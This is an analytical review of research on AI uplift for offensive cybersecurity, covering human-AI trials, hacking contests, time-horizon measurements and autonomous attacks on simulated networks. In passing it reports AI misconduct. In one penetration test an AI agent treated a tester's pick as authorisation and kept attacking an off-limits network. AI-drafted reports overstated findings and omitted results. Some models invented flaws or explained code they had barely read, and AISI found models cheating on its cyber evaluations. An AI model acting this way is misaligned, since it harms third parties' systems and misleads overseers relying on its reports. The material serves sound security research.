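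The retest used newer models, ran them as agents instead of chatbots, and no longer relied on people of limited skill to relay commands and results. Because all three changed together, the two studies cannot show how much each contributed. Separating their effects would take further runs on the same chains, such as Opus 4.1 working as an agent, or novices using Opus 4.6 as a chatbot. Other research gives some idea of what those runs might show.

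Models improved quickly over this period. Lyptus Research measured how long human experts need for tasks that a model completes half the time, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The figure was about three hours for Opus 4.6, and Lyptus estimated that it had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. RAND describes the chatbots in its trial as the leading models of August 2025 and says its retest reflects April 2026. Over those eight months, these rates would lengthen the tasks that models can complete by a factor of roughly 2.6 to 3.3. If an expert needs two hours for one of RAND's harder chains, a gain of that size could be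 enough for models to go from usually failing it to usually completing it.

Failures caused by weak AI advice can also be mistaken for a lack of skill in the user. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from SecureBio and RAND, re-examines the records of the biology trial. The original scoring suggested that 56 of 60 people with AI had chosen the right materials for one task, yet only 12 completed it, so a lack of hands-on skill seemed to be the main obstacle. But according to the laboratory notebooks, only 29 people had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. The mid-2025 models had often given wrong advice that 2026 models no longer give, and they coped much worse with poor prompts. If the same holds in security, a better model makes up for some of the user's weakness, so the explanations based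 on the model and on the user overlap.

The best evidence on the move to agents comes from a university hacking contest with 17 new challenges. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) offered 41 of the 95 competitors a chat assistant that ran three Claude models, including Opus 4.1, which RAND's trial also used. They also ran these models on the same challenges in four agent programs, without human help. Each agent had up to three attempts per challenge. The table gives the number of challenges solved.

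| Agent program | Haiku 3.5 | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench agent | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| NYU agent | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Claude Code | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Proprietary security agent | 3 | 10 | 12 |

The results depended heavily on both the model and the program around it. Opus 4.1 solved between 2 and 10 challenges, depending on the program. The better programs let the model install tools and type commands directly, while the weaker ones limited it to a fixed set. But Haiku 3.5, the weakest model, solved no more than 3 with any program. The best combination would have come second among the human teams, running for about four hours and costing less than $100.

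Claude Code with Opus 4.1 solved 8 of the 17. This pairs the program from RAND's retest with a model from its trial, so a 2025 agent might well have solved some of the chains that people with chatbots failed to solve, though probably not all of them. Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* also supports this. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which RAND's participants had used as chatbots, were among the agents that were highly proficient at directed tasks, though they did less well with less direction. Claude Code is not enough if the model is too weak or the target too hard. In an open-ended penetration test described in *Beyond Automation* (2026), Claude Code with a DeepSeek model, working alone, gained no foothold on any internal machine.

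Tang and colleagues also report that, before the contest, most players said they preferred to understand a command before running it. But the median time between the assistant's suggestion and the player's message with the resulting output was 23 seconds, and players rejected fewer than 1 percent of suggestions after reviewing them. The challenge author, who read some of the logs, thought players were essentially serving as an interface between the AI and the computer. An agent does not need a person in that role. Refusals may also be part of the explanation, since 91 percent of them occurred in the conversations of people with little experience of AI, and the agents did not have the same trouble.

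Tang and colleagues conclude from this that poor prompts and missing context often held teams back more than the models' reasoning did. The comparison is imperfect because 54 of the competitors were outside the study and the agents had a fixed number of attempts. Still, it suggests that a capable model can perform worse when a novice directs it than when it works alone.

A skilled person can have the opposite effect. The developers of the proprietary agent retried the five challenges it had failed, this time giving it brief human help. It solved two more, which would have put it in first place. In one of them, the agent had used its whole budget trying to run a program that needed a graphical display, which its environment lacked. It needed only a little residual expertise. A person with experience in this kind of work told it to study the code instead, supplied a file that a firewall had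 blocked, and later prompted it to look more widely through the code.

The reversal therefore probably has all three causes. Removing the novice and letting the model act on its own would have helped even in 2025, but solving all of RAND's challenges most likely required the newer models too.

### Exercises without a defender

RAND's challenges used passive systems, which had vulnerabilities but nobody to notice an intruder. An agent's score in such an exercise does not depend on how many alarms it would set off. Neither study measured whether an attacker could stay hidden, and attackers have no good way to check this themselves.

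The exercises are also easier than real attacks because their designers make sure there is a way in. Someone attacking a real company doesn't know whether another hour of work can succeed. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents the safety tests of another AI model, lists further gaps in its capture-the-flag challenges, which did not test whether an attacker could keep access to a system or operate against hardened real-world targets. The report treats a strong score as necessary but not sufficient evidence that a model would help with real attacks.

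Sperisen and colleagues likewise think that their own method, the capture-the-flag exercise, may be close to saturation, the point at which models solve nearly everything and the scores stop being informative. Simulated networks may also be nearing saturation. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest one AISI had built in December 2026. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include active defenders, although these tests cost more to build and their results depend on how good the defenders are. Defenders may also have AI, and a test of attack alone doesn't measure what they gain from it.

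Sperisen and colleagues nevertheless consider it reasonable to assume that unskilled novices can exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now". The lack of a defender in RAND's exercise weakens this inference less than it would weaken a claim about banks or intelligence agencies, because a small firm with an old, unpatched server and nobody reading its logs is fairly similar to the exercise's passive targets.

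## How skill changes what people gain from AI

RAND's trial was too small to show whether novices or technical people gain more from a chatbot. If the "last few percent" argument is right, experts should gain more, because only they can supply what the output lacks. But experts can already do much of the work, which leaves AI less to add. AI might therefore either narrow or widen the gap between novices and experts. Results published in 2026 seem mixed. In one experiment, novices caught up with experts. In another, AI more than doubled the average score of experienced testers, but the highest scorer worked without it. In a large hacking contest, the best teams gained the most speed from AI.

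### Understanding a program

Reverse engineering means working out what a program does without its source code. Analysts use it to study malware, and researchers use it to look for flaws in commercial software. In *Decompiling the Synergy* (2026), Basque, Doria and colleagues tested 24 self-described novices and 24 self-described experts. The novices already had two years of experience on average, compared with six for the experts.

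Each participant studied two small programs, with AI help on one of them, chosen at random. They could read the code but not run it. The AI models, which included GPT-4o and others of its generation, could summarise a piece of code, suggest names for its parts, identify a known algorithm or look for vulnerabilities. For each program, participants explained in writing how someone could get a secret text out of it, and graders scored each explanation from 0 to 8. The researchers recorded a total of 109 hours of work.

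The main measure was the rate of understanding, calculated as points divided by minutes. Novices averaged 0.07 with AI and 0.04 without it, a rise of about 98 percent when calculated from the unrounded figures. That is roughly four points an hour instead of two and a half. With AI, the novices' rate no longer differed significantly from the experts'. The experts' rate barely changed.

A rate can rise because someone understands more or because she finishes sooner, and the rate alone doesn't show which. With groups of 24, the lack of a significant difference also doesn't prove that the novices had become as good as the experts. Novices' results with AI varied widely. Five of the ten people who did best with it were novices, but so were nine of the ten who did worst.

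The best and worst users asked the AI questions with about equal frequency, but the worst ten kept returning to the same piece of code. They asked 3.4 questions per piece, compared with 1.7 for the best ten. Nine of the best ten asked all their questions about a piece of code on their first visit to it. This may be a good habit that novices could copy, or the best users may simply have understood the code quickly and had no reason to ask again.

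With AI, experts got through four standard algorithms more than twice as fast, but took at least three times as long on two pieces of custom code. People who worked out their own names for parts of the code tended to understand the program better, but using names supplied by the AI was not linked to better understanding. Basque and colleagues suspect that choosing a name forces analysts to commit to a theory of what the code does, and that they skip this step when the AI chooses the name.

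The clearest harm came from vulnerabilities that the AI invented. Three participants reported a nonexistent memory flaw that the AI had suggested, and they spent more than three times the average time on that code. The suggestion looked like a finding, and they could not run the program to test it. EURECOM, a French research school that took part in the study, says in its summary that AI suggestions misled people in about 20 percent of sessions. The paper gives a lower figure. Of the 96 explanations, 20 contained a misunderstanding, but ten of these came from people working without AI, and only three contained a flaw that the AI had invented.

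These assistants dated from 2024 and could not explore the program by themselves. In *Humans vs. Machines* (2026), Doria, De Rosa and colleagues gave the same two programs to nine newer models that worked alone with the same analysis software. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 understood both programs about as well as the ten best people and finished in around 11 minutes, four to seven times faster than those people.

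Weaker models did far worse, and 17 of their runs scored zero. In 12 of these, the model made at most two useful requests to the software and then submitted a full explanation of code it had hardly read. Such an explanation would mislead a novice. A user would need little skill to get a good account of a program this small from one of the three best models, but would need to know enough to reject a weak model's account. Neither program contained the disguises that malware writers add to resist analysis, so the result may not carry over to malware.

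### Getting into a network

A penetration test is more open-ended than understanding a program, which has a definite answer, because the tester has to decide where to look, how long to persist and what counts as a result. In the *Beyond Automation* experiment, 40 people with penetration testing experience had eight hours on a simulated company network. The researchers paired people with similar experience and randomly assigned one person in each pair to work with AI. That person used Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a cheaper model well behind the frontier. The researchers chose this model partly because it rarely refused authorised testing work.

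Participants knew only one address and which systems they had permission to test. An outer zone faced the internet, and three internal networks lay behind a firewall. Experts gave each confirmed finding between 1 point, for information with no demonstrated harm, and 8 points, for complete control of a system. The researchers also ran the same AI once without a person.

| | People with AI | People without AI | AI alone |
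|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
| Median score | 56.5 | 13 | |
| Highest score | 135 | 158 | |
| Mean number of findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Reached an internal system | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |
| Acted outside the permitted scope | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Yes |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with AI scored higher. The median score was more than four times as high with AI as without it, and the mean was about two and a half times as high, but the top score was lower. The top scorer without AI earned almost 30 percent of that group's points, compared with about 10 percent for the top scorer with AI. AI seems to narrow the gap between stronger and weaker testers, but the evidence is indirect. The paper does not break the gains down by experience, only one pair came from the lowest of its four experience categories, and the highest score came from one exceptional tester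 without AI.

People without AI made 16 findings that no AI user made, 11 of them of high or critical severity. AI users made 58 that nobody without AI made, but they tended to take the same route. Of the 13 who reached an internal system, 12 got in through the same finance application. Two of the three people who got inside without AI went through the network's gateway instead. Only one AI user had the model try the gateway, on her own initiative, and the attempt failed. So a defender who runs the attackers' model before they do could still miss what a skilled person would find.

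The run without a person missed the decisive part of the test. It scored 76, more than the average tester with AI, and its 22 findings were valid. But all of them were in the outer zone, where the AI kept working on one website while the finance application was open to anyone who tried it. An owner who saw only the score would think the test had gone very well.

However, the AI was run alone only once. Seven of the 20 people with the same AI also failed to get inside, so if the AI alone had the same chance of success as they did, a single run would fail 35 percent of the time. The result doesn't establish that a person was necessary for this model, and it is even weaker evidence about frontier models such as those that beat AISI's hardest simulated network.

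### What people added

The researchers counted 1,131 human interventions in the records of the AI-assisted tests. Nearly half told the AI what to do next, about a fifth restricted or stopped it, and only 40 pointed out a mistake. In about two thirds of all cases, the AI continued on the path it was already following. These counts suggest that people used their remaining expertise more often to choose a direction than to catch errors, though a single correction can matter more than a dozen instructions.

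Some of the testers' choices decided the outcome. When the AI reported that no promising route remained, one tester stopped. Another asked for a broader search after the AI reported that it had exhausted its attempts, and it then got inside. A third directed the AI to the finance application and away from the website where it had spent its time when unaided. A fourth noticed that an attempt was taking longer than it should and asked why. The AI found the problem, changed its approach and eventually gained full control of an internal machine.

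These interventions did not all require the same skill. It takes experience to know how long an attempt should take, but anyone can tell an AI to keep looking, and a line in its instructions would probably have the same effect. Some of what looks like expertise in this experiment may therefore be persistence, which is easy to automate. At least once, the AI corrected a tester who had misread information about the network.

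Testers who intervened more often scored higher, with a correlation of 0.70. Of two testers who used about the same number of AI tokens, one intervened 14 times and scored 12, while the other intervened 83 times and scored 135. Some of the interventions were probably a result of success rather than a cause of it, because a tester who gets further into a network has more to decide.

Tang and colleagues found a similar difference between strong and weak players in their university contest. Strong players told the assistant what they had noticed and what they suspected, such as a server that seemed to delay its replies on purpose. Weak players often resubmitted the whole challenge repeatedly, hoping for a better answer, which the researchers call "answer shopping". This succeeded 13 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for novices' requests overall. Retrying probably helped so little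 because these players did it within one conversation, so the earlier wrong answers remained in the model's context.

One player with no experience in any of the contest's subjects kept asking the AI for explanations, used what he learned in his next request, and finished second among players of his level. He said afterwards that his greatest limitation was not knowing what to ask.

In the same contest, experience with AI seemed to make up for some missing security knowledge. Among players with much AI experience but little security knowledge, 64 percent reached middling or high scores, while 85 percent of those lacking both solved at most one challenge. But Tang and colleagues measured AI experience by the number of security challenges a player had already solved with AI's help, so it partly reflects practice at contests. Basque and colleagues found no benefit from earlier use of AI in reverse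 engineering, but their participants mostly pressed buttons that sent prompts written by the researchers, so skill at prompting could make little difference.

### Reports and permission

All 20 AI users in *Beyond Automation* had the AI help write their reports. Graders rejected 25.5 percent of this group's 411 findings because the evidence did not support them or because they repeated other findings. The published figures imply that the graders also rejected about 19 percent of the 139 findings from people without AI, so AI made the average finding only a little less reliable. The larger burden for the graders was having about three times as many findings to check from the AI users.

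Some of the errors would have been hard for a client to notice. One report described a suspected flaw in a password system as an account takeover, though none had occurred. Another tester found the same flaw and told the AI to write that the attack was incomplete, and his report was accurate. A third report named the wrong machine as the source of stolen passwords.

After long tests, the AI's reports also omitted results that it had recorded earlier. The evidence was spread across 2,250 files from different sessions and stages of the work. When two testers asked the AI to check its records, it found the missing results. The testers did not need deep knowledge to repair the report, but they had to suspect that it was incomplete, and a novice has no reason to suspect this when a report looks finished.

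People with AI also made 505 attempts on systems outside the permitted scope, compared with 8 by people without it. Four testers account for 87 percent of the 505, but 15 of the 20 made at least one. In one test, the AI included a forbidden network in a list of suggestions, and the tester picked it. The AI treated this as authorisation and continued even after it had identified the network as off limits. For a professional, one such action can damage a stranger's system or break the law. This part of the last few percent burdens only honest users, because criminals don't work within a permitted scope, although the extra activity may also make an intruder easier to detect.

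### Contest results

The strongest claims that AI multiplies skill come from Hack The Box, a company that sells security training. In November 2025 it held a three-day contest of 36 challenges. Teams could enter either without AI or with AI agents supervised by humans. Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report*, published in March 2026, compares the 120 AI teams and 958 human teams that attempted at least one challenge. The table shows how many times higher the AI teams' solve rate was and how many times faster they were.

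| Teams compared | Solve rate | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Top 25% | 2.84 | 1.4 to 1.7 |
| Top 10% | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Top 5% | 1.69 | 4.1 |

The same contest supports both views. As teams get better, AI adds less to what they can solve and more to how fast they solve it. Hack The Box says in its press release that lower-performing AI teams were 12.5 percent slower and often got stuck in unproductive loops. The claim that AI made weak teams worse is based on this finding, but it concerns only their speed. Hack The Box also says that AI helped lower-ranked teams solve considerably more challenges.

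Neither column measures the effect of AI cleanly. The fall in the first column is partly arithmetic, because when human teams solve 80 percent of the challenges, AI teams can solve at most 1.25 times as many. Hack The Box calculated the figure of 3.2 by taking the ratio of AI to human solve rates for each challenge and averaging those ratios, so challenges that hardly any human team solved can raise it a great deal. Suppose a contest has two challenges. AI teams solve the first 50 percent of the time and the second 5 percent, while human teams solve them 40 percent and 1 percent of the time. The average of the ratios is about 3.1, but AI teams solve only about a third more challenges overall. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, Hack The Box puts the solve rates at 27 percent for AI teams and 16 percent for human teams, a ratio of 1.7.

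The speed figures for each challenge include only the teams that solved it. If AI lets weaker teams solve harder challenges slowly, their times make the AI average slower, while the human teams that failed aren't counted. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that AI teams were marginally slower on average among all teams that solved at least one challenge, whereas the company's own report says the median AI team was 43 percent faster. Both could be true if a few AI teams took very long. The factor of 4.1 probably rests on very few teams, since the top 5 percent of 120 teams is six.

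Most importantly, teams chose for themselves whether to use AI. More than half of the human teams that attempted a challenge solved none, which suggests that many were casual entrants. Teams that set up hacking agents are likely to be more serious. Hack The Box concludes that companies should train their staff in security and in the use of AI, and it sells that training. Its commercial interest doesn't make the data wrong, and it also published a result unfavorable to AI, with the best human team solving all 36 challenges and the best AI team solving 32.

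Evidence from a later contest has the same weakness. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that 17 of the top 25 teams in its 2026 event had agent accounts, as did 33 of the top 100. The company accepts that this does not prove agents improved the results, since good teams may have been quicker to adopt them.

When AI can solve nearly every challenge in a contest, scores no longer distinguish the contestants. In *Skill or Shortcut?*, Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026) studied six years of picoCTF, a student contest run by Carnegie Mellon University. In 2021, the leading team finished 5,150 points ahead of the fiftieth. In 2026, the top 50 teams all solved every challenge, and only their speed decided the ranking. Nearly half of that year's active first-time entrants solved at least one hard challenge, about twice the usual share in earlier years. The researchers did not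 observe who used AI, but they consider AI the most plausible main cause of these changes.

They also found that returning players had become less likely to rise in the rankings. Of those who came back before AI tools were common, 84 percent rose, compared with 41 percent of those who came back after 2023. This may be because students who rely on AI learn less. But newcomers had also become much stronger, and a ranking measures a player against everyone else, so a returning player could learn a good deal and still fall.

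### Why levelling and multiplying can both occur

Suppose a task has a routine part and a part that takes judgement, and both have to succeed. An expert succeeds at the routine part 90 percent of the time and at the judgement part 80 percent of the time. For a novice, the figures are 20 and 10 percent. If AI raises everyone to 95 percent on the routine part but doesn't help with judgement, the novice matches the expert in a test of the routine part alone. On the whole task, the novice's chance of success rises almost fivefold, from 2 to 9.5 percent, but she still fails about nine times out of ten. The expert's chance rises from 72 to 76 percent. If the AI also does the routine part in minutes, the expert saves most of her working day, and by that measure she gains more than the novice.

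Differences in what the studies tested account for much of the apparent conflict. Basque and colleagues tested how well people understood small programs, and much of the score came from things AI does well, such as recognising a standard algorithm. The network test required more judgement about where to go next. People using AI did much better on average in that test, but the best of them did no better than the best people without it. Hack The Box measured speed as well as success, and found that the best teams gained most in speed.

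The tools differed too. A summary of code helps a novice who can't read it, but an expert may need as long to check the summary as to read the code. EURECOM draws a parallel with a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which experienced programmers worked 19 percent more slowly with the AI of early 2025, largely because they had to check and correct its output. An agent that tests its own work leaves the expert less to check and can take over hours of routine work. This helps explain why testers with many years of experience could gain from Claude Code when expert reverse engineers had gained little from GPT-4o.

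The studies also deserve different weight. AI was assigned at random in Basque and colleagues' study and in the network test, so the differences they found are probably effects of AI. Hack The Box's teams chose whether to use AI, so the differences between them also reflect the kind of team that chooses it. The two experiments favour levelling, at least on average and among people who already know something of the field. Neither experiment included complete beginners, the people the "last few percent" argument is mainly about.

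How long the user's judgement remains decisive depends on how much of it agents can take over. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026) reports that student teams that gave their AI more autonomy completed more challenges. The difference was clearest on work that consisted of quick attempts and repeated checks. The teams were not assigned at random, but the pattern is consistent with novices doing better when they intervene less. An experiment could test this by giving beginners and experts the same frontier agent on an open-ended target, and also running the agent many times alone. If all three did equally well, the agent would have supplied the missing expertise. If only the experts broke in, the last few percent would still require human expertise.

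## Tests of AI working without a human expert

The most direct way to find out whether a task still needs an expert is to have a model attempt it without human help. If the model succeeds, a person no longer has to supply what AI output used to lack on that task. A failure is harder to interpret, because a newer model, or the same model with a larger budget, might have succeeded.

### Forescout's tests in early 2025

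Between February and April 2025, the security company Forescout tested AI models that an opportunistic attacker could obtain. Some were free to download, some came from well-known companies, and some were "underground" models that sellers advertised to criminals as unrestricted. The researchers found 23 underground models but could test only 11. Sellers had apparently abandoned seven of the others, including some offered with "lifetime access" for up to $300.

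Each model was given up to four tasks. Two involved finding a flaw in about 350 lines of code, and 48 percent of the models failed one and 55 percent failed the other. The other two involved writing a working exploit for a small vulnerable program, and 66 percent failed the easier one and 93 percent failed the harder one.

The 93 percent is a little misleading because it includes models that failed the easier exploit and so never tried the harder one. About 16 models tried it, and three succeeded: DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3-mini-high, all from the commercial group. None of the three completed every task. In one of the two pieces of code, each found a related weakness but missed the flaw itself.

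The exploit tasks tested AI working with a researcher, not AI alone. The models worked as chatbots, while the researcher ran the commands, interpreted errors and steered the models away from approaches that could not work. The researcher also corrected small mistakes without mentioning them, so as not to "distract" the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded at the harder exploit on its third attempt, after an earlier attempt failed after more than two hours.

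Forescout concluded that an attacker needed enough knowledge to spot and correct answers that were convincing but partly wrong, and that the models' confident tone could mislead inexperienced attackers. This is nearly the same as the "last few percent" argument. Forescout based its conclusion on what its own researchers had to do, and no novices took part.

Some of what they did hardly counts as expertise. One correction adapted the code to a different version of its programming language, a change an agent would probably make itself after reading the error message. Abandoning a hopeless approach took more understanding. Forescout expected agents to reduce the user's work, and it found that tasks that were difficult in February had become more feasible by April.

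### Time horizons

Success rates on fixed tasks give a rough measure of models' progress. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, models completed apprentice-level security tasks half the time, compared with just over 10 percent in early 2024. But a success rate depends on which tasks the evaluator chose, and it stops measuring progress once models can complete nearly all of them.

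AISI estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model completes at a stated reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. A model with an 80 percent horizon of two hours succeeds four times out of five on tasks that take an expert two hours, although the model may finish them in minutes.

The usual method comes from METR. Evaluators establish how long each task takes an expert, have the model try all of them, and fit a curve to the way its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. A common form of the curve is

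p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where p is the chance of success, t the length of the task, h the 50 percent horizon, and b a number that sets how steeply success falls. Suppose that h is four hours and b is 1. The model then succeeds half the time on four-hour tasks and 80 percent of the time on one-hour tasks. It reaches 99 percent only on tasks that take an expert about two and a half minutes.

The relevant horizon depends on whether the user can check the result. If she has an accurate automatic checker, she can retry after a failure, so the 50 percent horizon is good enough for many purposes. Without one, the 80 percent horizon is a better guide to whether she can do without an expert, though one result in five would still be wrong and she would not know which. The difference is larger when tasks depend on each other. A sequence of five tasks succeeds 3 percent of the time at 50 percent reliability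 and 33 percent of the time at 80 percent.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months at both levels of reliability. The two horizons grow at the same rate if the curve keeps its shape. In February 2026, AISI revised the figure for 80 percent reliability to 4.7 months, based on progress since reasoning models arrived in late 2024. A model that can handle one-hour tasks would need two years of progress to reach eight-hour tasks at the older rate, or 14 months at the newer one.

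A separate estimate by Lyptus Research, based on tests with ten security professionals, also suggests acceleration. The Decoder reports a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019, compared with 5.7 months since 2024.

The latest models are too capable for the AI Security Institute's tasks to measure their limits. In May 2026, the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had done much better than the 4.7-month trend predicted, and that it could not yet tell whether this was a single jump or a new, faster trend. Both models succeeded nearly every time on its longest tasks, which take an expert 12 hours. Estimating a model's horizon requires tasks long enough for its success rate to fall, so these tasks cannot distinguish a true horizon of 20 hours from one of 200.

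AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to compare models fairly. Without the limit, success rates are too high to calculate a horizon, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. The published horizons therefore understate what the models could do for someone willing to pay for more tokens.

The tests may also overstate what AI can do without an expert. The tasks are narrow and cover only some of the skills a real attack requires. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that it had found models cheating in every one of its cyber evaluations. A model that triggers the success signal without doing the task gets credit for it unless someone reads the record of what it did. A novice who relied on a similar checker could also mistake a false success for a real one.

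### Exploits with an automatic checker

In January 2026, Heelan tested agents on the kind of task that best meets his two conditions. He gave them a zero-day in a small interpreter for JavaScript, the programming language used in web pages, and asked for exploits in six scenarios with different protections and goals. The agents wrote more than 40 working exploits. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Claude Opus 4.5 solved four. Most solutions took less than an hour, and the hardest took GPT-5.2 about three hours and $50. A program checked each exploit by running it and testing whether it did something the interpreter should have prevented.

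Nobody had to interpret errors or suggest a different approach, as people had to in Forescout's tests less than a year earlier. Mercer and Watson's concern that the GPT-4 agents might have found exploits online also applies less here, because nobody had published an exploit for a zero-day.

Later models still fail at many such tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests in which models had to find unknown vulnerabilities in real software and hardware. The table shows the models' success rates at each difficulty level.

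| Level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The improvement is large, but GPT-6 Astra failed more often than not at every level above easy. The difficulty levels also don't match the models' results. GPT-5.6 Sol did no worse on hard challenges than on easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on hard than on medium. An expert's sense of difficulty may therefore be a poor guide to where a model will need help.

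Tests built on old flaws can overstate a model's ability. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, reports that the model scored 100 percent on a set of exploit tasks called ExploitBench, but 39 percent on a version rebuilt from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. The model may have learned about the older flaws in training, or the recent ones may be harder. Either way, the 39 percent is probably the better guide to how the model would do against a newly disclosed flaw.

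These failures differ from the ones Forescout described because the user isn't misled by code that looks finished. When an exploit fails its check, she knows it doesn't work. She may still need an expert to get further, and on the elite challenges that expert would have to be very good.

### Simulated networks

An attack on a whole network is a closer test of the "last few percent" argument because it joins many steps. Attacking the AI Security Institute's small test network, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps. In April 2026, the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all of them, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

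Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, so its seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Opus 4.6 is one of the two models that RAND's researchers used to solve all of their challenges for less than $20. An agent that can complete everything in one exercise may still get only halfway through a longer one, which a novice who had seen only the first result would not expect.

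Models closed the remaining gap within months. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish the network, which had no active defences. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview doubled the earlier success rate. That version was also the first model to beat Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system.

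AISI had meanwhile been building a harder network, Zero Energy, which imitates the office network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. It took five months to design, build and secure. AISI worked with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no planted route for models to find, so nobody could be sure in advance that there was a way through. It therefore lacks one of the main artificial features of RAND's challenges.

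On December 1, 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both models had compromised the network without human help in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time, although AISI thinks it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

| Network | Model | Successful runs |
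|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (later version) | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview (later version) | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Succeeding in all 12 runs supports a reliability of roughly 80 percent or more on this network, but it cannot establish 99 percent. If the true success rate were 78 percent, 12 successes in a row would still happen about one time in 20.

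The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models cost around $10 or $11 an hour, so the newer one was cheaper because it was faster. Headlines about a network falling in five hours refer to the best run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some coverage also compared those five hours with five months of work by AISI, but AISI spent those months building the network, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. A fair comparison would put human attackers on the same network.

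CNA's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as saying that the models "autonomously conducted original and experimental security research", which it had not seen in earlier tests. They formed hypotheses, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools, whereas Mercer and Watson had thought in June 2024 that models lacked the foresight for sophisticated malware. Repairing a tool that doesn't work is close to the definition of residual expertise. The models also handled a good deal of ambiguity on Zero Energy, although the Bishop Fox and PentesterLab posts of 2026 assign the ambiguous final part of a test to people.

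AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in the company's safety framework. OpenAI's criteria for that level are that a model can either find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. Zero Energy is evidence that the models meet the second criterion.

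### The conditions of the test

Three conditions made the models' task easier than a real attack would be, or at least different from one.

AISI had switched off the safeguards that make the models refuse or limit help with hacking. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and reserves a more permissive version for approved security users. A novice with the public product therefore can't simply repeat the test. Her obstacle is access rather than skill, and access may become easier to get. In July 2026, AISI found that leading models with freely downloadable weights performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. If that lag holds, comparable models could be available without enforceable safeguards by the middle of 2027. AISI warned that its finding does not predict whether open models will match more recent jumps, such as Mythos Preview's.

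A setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no passwords or other credentials, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a first foothold. The result is therefore much stronger evidence about taking over a network from inside than about breaking in from outside. Some real attackers start from a similar position, such as those who buy access from another criminal. AISI will test the two starting points separately in the next version.

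Zero Energy had automatic security controls but no active defender. It was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. The smaller size gave the models less to search but also fewer ways in. AISI considers the results a lower bound on what the models can do.

Even so, an expert doesn't have to finish the work when software can tell whether it succeeded. Leading models finished it themselves on Heelan's exploits, RAND's challenges and AISI's networks. On tasks of this kind, the difficulty of the target limits the models, and a user without expertise now gets much the same result as an expert, provided that someone has set up the model and given it a goal. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) concludes that the progress of these models changes the risk calculation for every organisation.

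### Stealth and judgement

There is much less evidence on stealth. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 narrowly defined challenges from Irregular at least once, but evasion is only one of the three subjects they cover. The total does not show how reliably the model evades detection. Reliability matters because an intruder who is noticed may not get another attempt.

A faster attack gives a defender less time to notice it. If a defender has a 5 percent chance of noticing the intruder each hour, an attack as long as GPT-6 Astra's median run would go unnoticed 11 percent of the time, and one as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's would go unnoticed 45 percent of the time. A faster model can therefore get past more defenders without being any better at hiding. This calculation assumes that both models are equally noisy per hour, but a model that does more each hour may well be noisier. Only a test with a defender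 who can detect the model and remove it would settle this, and AISI had not run one on Zero Energy.

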